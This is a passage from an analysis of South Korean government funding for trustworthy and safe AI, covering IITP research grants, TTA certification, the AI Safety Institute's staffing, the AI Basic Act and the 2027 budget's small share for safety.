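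The robustness project was less advanced than the other two new ones. The timetable lists a feasibility study and detailed planning for explainability and fairness, but only project planning for robustness. It is unconfirmed whether the ministry later funded the robustness project and, if so, whom it paid and how much.

The research plan also focuses on attacks, although the strategy's definition of robustness includes extreme operating conditions. One of the strategy's examples is a Tesla that hit an overturned truck on a Taiwanese motorway in June 2020 while driving itself. Nobody had tampered with the image, and the ministries classed the crash as a safety failure, but safety had no research project of its own. The third project might have covered some such accidents, since its robot example includes preventing malfunctions as well as attacks.

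### Checking explanations and checking products

The KAIST-led explainability grant is the clearest case of IITP funding for verification research, since its title includes the verification of explanations. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) acknowledges the grant's partial support for one contributor, but it is about comparing how humans and machines represent information. PnPXAI's scores for explanations are closer to a practical test. But a company could pass such a test with an accurate explanation of a discriminatory model, because the test assesses only the explanation.

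TTA, the standards body, is responsible for checking whole products. The strategy gives no budget for TTA's guidebook and certification, and the 65 billion won planned for explainability and fairness research does not cover them.

TTA presented the guidebook at a public seminar in Seoul on 23 November 2021. According to Jo, in *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*, the guidebook covered verification items and methods as well as technical requirements, although the strategy had left verification to a separate framework. Three professors, two company heads and a director from a state policy institute discussed the guidebook in a panel, while a consumer organisation took part in the session on the ethics checklist instead. Park Yoon-kyu, the ministry's head of ICT policy, said that trust had to come before the development of the AI industry. This was a stronger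 position than the ministry had taken earlier, when it was concerned that ethical issues should not hold the industry back.

The strategy shows how the ministries expected the guidebook to turn a principle into a test. For safety, developers would:

- define what counts as safe operation, and limit what the system can learn from;
- build in a response for when the system makes a wrong judgement;
- check that the system monitors its input and excludes abnormal data from training;
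- test it on randomly combined data, to see whether the training data were representative enough;
- test it on rare but dangerous situations, such as an unusual road accident.

The last test is probably the most valuable for a self-driving car, because average performance is a poor guide to rare accidents. But the test depends on someone thinking of the right accident. IITP's robustness research could help, since a tool that finds weaknesses automatically might discover cases that a developer would miss.

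The ministries also planned separate checks for training data. A data producer would have to review copyright and privacy law, show that the data were varied and sufficient, and measure whether the labels were accurate. The legal review might have caught Scatter Lab's use of private messages. Another check would test whether a model trained on the data performs well enough, but this is weak evidence of fairness because a model can perform well on average and badly for a small group.

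The ministries used a smart speaker to illustrate certification. The certifier would check the speaker's training data for bias, its speech and language processing for transparency and security, and its answers for fairness. A committee that included manufacturers and service companies would set the detailed requirements. This would bring in technical knowledge but also let companies help write the tests for their own products.

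The scheme was voluntary, but the ministries considered strong incentives to join. Public bodies might give certified products priority when buying, or require certification for taking part in public projects, which would leave companies that sold mainly to the government with little choice. The ministries also proposed that companies disclose their spending on trustworthiness, their certificates, their specialist staff and their completed training.

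The number of products TTA has certified is unconfirmed. It would show how many companies found certification worthwhile, but a buyer would also need the number of products that failed and the test results.

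## Budgets and the move toward AI safety research, 2023 to 2026

KAIST's explainability project began seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next four years the government cut research spending, restored it, and made generative AI a national priority. The effect of these changes is only partly visible, because the yearly budgets of the project and of the larger programme that probably contains it aren't public.

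### The 2024 cut

The cut is clear in the totals for all government research. The University of Seoul's *2026년도 정부 주요 R&D 예산(안) 발표*, a digest of ministry announcements, lists them in trillions of won:

| Year | All government research | Change on previous year | MSIT's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26.5 | −9.4% | 9.0 |
| 2025 | 29.6 | +11.5% | 9.7 |
| 2026 (proposal) | 35.3 | +19.3% | 11.8 |

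These percentages imply a budget of about 29.2 trillion won in 2023, so the 2025 budget was barely above the level before the cut. The ministry's ICT research budget grew by 12.9% in 2025 to 1.3156 trillion won, which implies about 1.17 trillion in 2024.

There appears to be no public account of how the cut affected the trustworthy AI projects. KAIST's team published work under the explainability grant in 2025, so the cut did not end that project, and there is no sign that its end date changed. It is unconfirmed whether the team received less money in 2024.

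A multi-year agreement would not necessarily have protected KAIST's funding. The Ministry of Science and ICT warned applicants in *2026년도 제1차 정보통신‧방송 기술개발 및 정보통신 표준개발지원사업 신규지원 대상과제 공고* (2026), a call for new ICT projects, that only the 2026 money was fixed and that later sums could change with each year's budget vote. If KAIST's award had the same condition and shrank in line with total government research spending, the team would have lost about 260 million won from an average year of 2.7 billion, which would hurt but probably not stop the work.

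### From biased products to advanced AI

In 2021 the ministries worried mainly about products such as recruitment tools and self-driving cars. By 2025 the ministry was also funding research on what it called the "existential and potential risks" of advanced AI, meaning systems with high performance and considerable autonomy.

This research was part of IITP's first round of new projects for 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Aims for Top 3 in AI* (2025) lists the main safety project as "Development of AI Safety Technologies for Coexistent and Trustworthy AI", with a budget of 7.95 billion won for that year. The winner and duration are unconfirmed. The budget is nearly three times the explainability award's yearly average, although several teams may share it. It is just under 5% of the 164.34 billion won that the ministry gave to the round's 140 new projects.

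IITP may have run a similar call in 2024 or 2026, but this is unconfirmed. The first call of 2026 opened on 2 January and covered nine fields, including AI and cybersecurity, but it is unclear whether any topics concerned the safety of language models or agents.

The general rules of the 2026 call show that the ministry wanted research to involve companies and move toward commercial use. A university or institute that leads a project beyond the basic stage must have a company as a partner. If the technology is expected to be close to market by the end of the project, companies must account for at least 40% of the final year's research budget, and the team must set aside a fifth of the project for commercial work. In the ministry's example, a 57-month project, the same length as KAIST's, has 45 months of research and 12 of commercial activity.

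These rules suit a component that a bank might buy better than they suit some safety research, because a test that exposes dangerous behaviour in a model has few obvious customers unless a law requires companies to run it. A more helpful rule lets reviewers change a project's goals, or stop it, when the technology around it has changed. A team with a plan from early 2022 might need that flexibility.

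### Spending on capability

IITP's safety money looks respectable beside some of its individual calls for more capable AI, and small beside others:

| Topic | Year of call or selection | Billion won | Period the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of advanced AI | 2025 | 7.95 | 2025 |
| Planning research on artificial general intelligence | 2025 | 3.75 | 2025 |
| Cloud computing on Korean AI chips | 2025 | 36.62 | 2025 |
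| Agentic AI | 2026 | 49 | Four years, to 2029 |
| Automated digital twins | 2026 | 35.2 | Four years |

The figure for cloud computing comes from The Korea Times' *IITP kicks off 2025 ICT R&D projects for AI, digital transformation* (2025). The last row covers computer replicas of industrial sites that build and run themselves with little human help. Kim Don-jung's *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (2026), a Korea University slide deck, lists four such projects at 8.8 billion won each.

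In 2025, safety research received twice as much funding as research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. But the ten AGI projects were only preliminary studies, some of which would receive further support through 2029. The ministry was already preparing a much larger programme, worth 1 trillion won, to develop general-purpose AI, according to *과학기술정보통신부, 2025년 업무계획 발표* (2025), a summary of the ministry's plans for the year by the law firm Shin & Kim.

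The Korea Times places the ten AGI studies under "human-centric" AI research. That term resembles the name of the programme thought to have funded the explainability and fairness projects, so the same programme may now be funding the AGI studies, but the resemblance is too loose to confirm this.

Among the projects to build AI capabilities, the agentic AI call is the closest to the safety project, since both deal with systems that act with some independence. Asia Business Daily's *IITP to Support Agentic AI Technology Development in Four Key Fields* describes work on medical ultrasound, emotional support, company systems and industrial sites. Each winning consortium gets 4.5 billion won for a year and a half of development and evaluation, followed by further projects worth 4 billion won to turn the results into products.

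Spread evenly over four years, the 49 billion won comes to about 12 billion a year, only 50% more than the 2025 safety funding. The goals in the announcement are more worrying than the sum. It describes a global push for agents that complete over 95% of their tasks with less than 10% human intervention. Less intervention gives people fewer chances to catch an agent's mistakes, and the announcement sets no limit on how often an agent may do something harmful, though the detailed requirements for bidders may include one.

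### The AI Safety Institute

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024, six months after it hosted the AI Seoul Summit. The institute is part of ETRI, one of KAIST's partners in the explainability project, and is based in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, the plan was to start with ten ETRI employees and some staff on loan from other bodies, then add about 20 people after 2025. They would work in three divisions: policy, evaluation and technology.

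The institute describes itself on its recruitment page, *AISI Career*, as a hub for AI safety experiments and for bringing the latest methods to Korea. It also studies new risks that may appear as AI develops. This work overlaps with the research IITP funds at universities, but there is no sign that the institute took over any IITP project. KAIST kept the explainability grant, and IITP selected the teams for the 2025 safety research after the institute opened. It is unconfirmed whether the institute was on one of those teams.

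The institute's exact budget is also unconfirmed. Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* that in October 2025 the institute's head, Kim Myuhng-joo, expected "sharply increased funding" for 2026 and planned to spend it on more testing and on partnerships with groups such as the American company Scale AI. Kim also thought that safety institutes around the world were shifting their focus from hypothetical threats posed by the models themselves to malicious use by people. This emphasis differed from the ministry's language about existential risk earlier that year.

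Nearly a year later, the institute still had only six people evaluating AI systems. Kim Dong-won's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026) reports that the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon published the figure in September 2026. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compares the six with 200 evaluators in Britain and 34 in the United States, and reports that the institute also trails both countries and Japan in money and computing power.

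The Korean count leaves out the institute's policy staff, and the countries may define "evaluator" differently. But six people would struggle to test even the leading Korean models thoroughly, let alone foreign ones that change every few months. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Lee asked for more staff and argued that promoting AI and making it safe were equally important, as Jeong Jong-o (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] '더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*.

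Kim Myuhng-joo wants the institute to do more than testing. In an interview before its second anniversary, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), he argued that people who never use AI can also be harmed by it, and that citizens need somewhere to take the new problems it causes them. Such a service would need its own staff.

### What the AI Basic Act asks for

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which combines 19 earlier bills, on 26 December 2024. The Act took effect in January 2026. The OECD's database of AI policies lists the Act's measures as including support for research and development, a national AI plan and a legal basis for the AI Safety Institute. The Act also requires companies to meet transparency, safety and accountability obligations for generative AI and for AI in sensitive uses.

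Korean law calls AI "high-impact" when it is used in areas such as hiring, lending, medicine and education, where it can seriously affect someone's rights or safety. This category is close to the high-risk category in the 2021 strategy. Demand for the older research on bias and explanations is most likely to come from impact assessments of these systems.

The duties for generative AI require tools other than attribution methods, which do not help mark fake videos. In its plans for 2025, the ministry listed watermarks for deepfakes and safety standards for high-impact AI among the rules it still had to write.

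How much demand the Act creates will depend on enforcement, which has started slowly. The National Information Society Agency is responsible for much of the work on high-impact AI, including guiding companies, supporting their impact assessments and preparing a system of checks. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*, reported that all eight of the agency's employees assigned to high-impact AI also had other duties. The agency's plan put this work at about 30%. If that means 30% of each person's time, it equals two to three full-time staff for the whole country. The agency's head, Kim Hyung-chul, told lawmakers that he would consider hiring more.

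A company that expects few checks has little reason to pay for a good explanation method when a cheap one will do. Better staffing at the agency might therefore increase the use of trustworthy AI research as much as another grant would.

Safety has a modest place in the national plan required by the Act. The National AI Strategy Committee and the ministry published the plan, which covers the years up to 2028, in February 2026. It aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. None of its 12 strategy areas has safety or trust in its name. The government's list of national tasks puts ethics, safety and trust under "AI basic society", which also covers spreading the benefits of AI to everyone.

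### The 2027 budget

The ministry proposed raising its AI budget by 84.3%, from 5.1 trillion won in 2026 to 9.42 trillion in 2027. Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reported that 3.85 trillion of the 2027 budget would buy 10,000 AI chips in the class of Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Another 800 billion would pay for training data, and 250 billion for a service offering Korean chatbots and agents to the whole population. The ministry's research budget across all fields would reach 14.1 trillion won, or 36% of the government's total research budget, according to Park Soo-hyung (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.6조…AI 9.4조원 '84.3% 증액'*.

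Lee Ju-hee, a ruling-party lawmaker, asked the ministry how much of the AI budget was for safety. The ministry answered that 27.4 billion won was for "safety and trust" and 6.149 trillion won was for performance and infrastructure. Park Jong-jin (2026) gives the ratio as 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024, in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Safety spending rose 36% from its 2026 level, which implies about 20 billion won that year, while spending on performance and infrastructure rose 116%.

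The ministry's figure for safety and trust in 2023 was zero, even though KAIST's explainability project was already running. The category covers safety evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments, but apparently not research on explanations, and perhaps not research on fairness either. The 27.4 billion won is therefore only part of what the ministry spends on trustworthy AI. Even adding the 13 billion won a year that the ministries planned in 2021 for explainability and fairness would lower the ratio only to about 152 to 1.

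Even without the chip purchase, the ratio is about 84 to 1. The purchase can reasonably be excluded because chips are expensive, while safety research mostly pays for people, and a government that buys 10,000 chips doesn't need to spend the same amount on testing what they produce. The public chatbot service alone would cost nine times as much as everything in the safety category, even though it would give the government a new reason to test Korean models.

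The ministry also spends money on protecting AI from hackers. Safety and security together make up 2.5% of the AI budget, according to Jeong's column *한쪽으로 치우친 과기정통부의 추* (2026). This implies roughly 210 billion won for security, several times the safety budget. Security research can stop someone from stealing or sabotaging a model, but it does much less about a model that behaves badly on its own, which was the subject of the 2025 safety call.

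The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had already answered in general terms in September, saying that AI needed both bold acceleration and brakes that worked properly. Jeong replied that the ministry had said more than it had done. After Lee Ju-hee brought up the budget at a hearing on 6 October, the ministry promised to announce safety measures in December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). Whether those measures come with new money is unconfirmed.

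The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December and kept the AI total at 9.4 trillion won. It is also unconfirmed whether the Assembly changed the 27.4 billion won for safety and trust. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reported a broader complaint from some researchers. Kim Kee-eung, a KAIST professor who heads the national AI research hub, feared that basic research would get too little even from a record budget, and asked the government not to forget young researchers and students while it tried to catch up with foreign companies. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University wanted the government to reserve some of its chips for university laboratories and small companies. This would also help researchers who study explanations or safety, since they can't examine a large model's inner workings without the computing power to run it.

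There is no public sign yet of a successor to the explainability and fairness projects planned for 2022 to 2026. If IITP keeps to its 2026 timetable, it will open its first call in early January and new research will start in April. A team that won a grant in that round would still need three months of funding from elsewhere.
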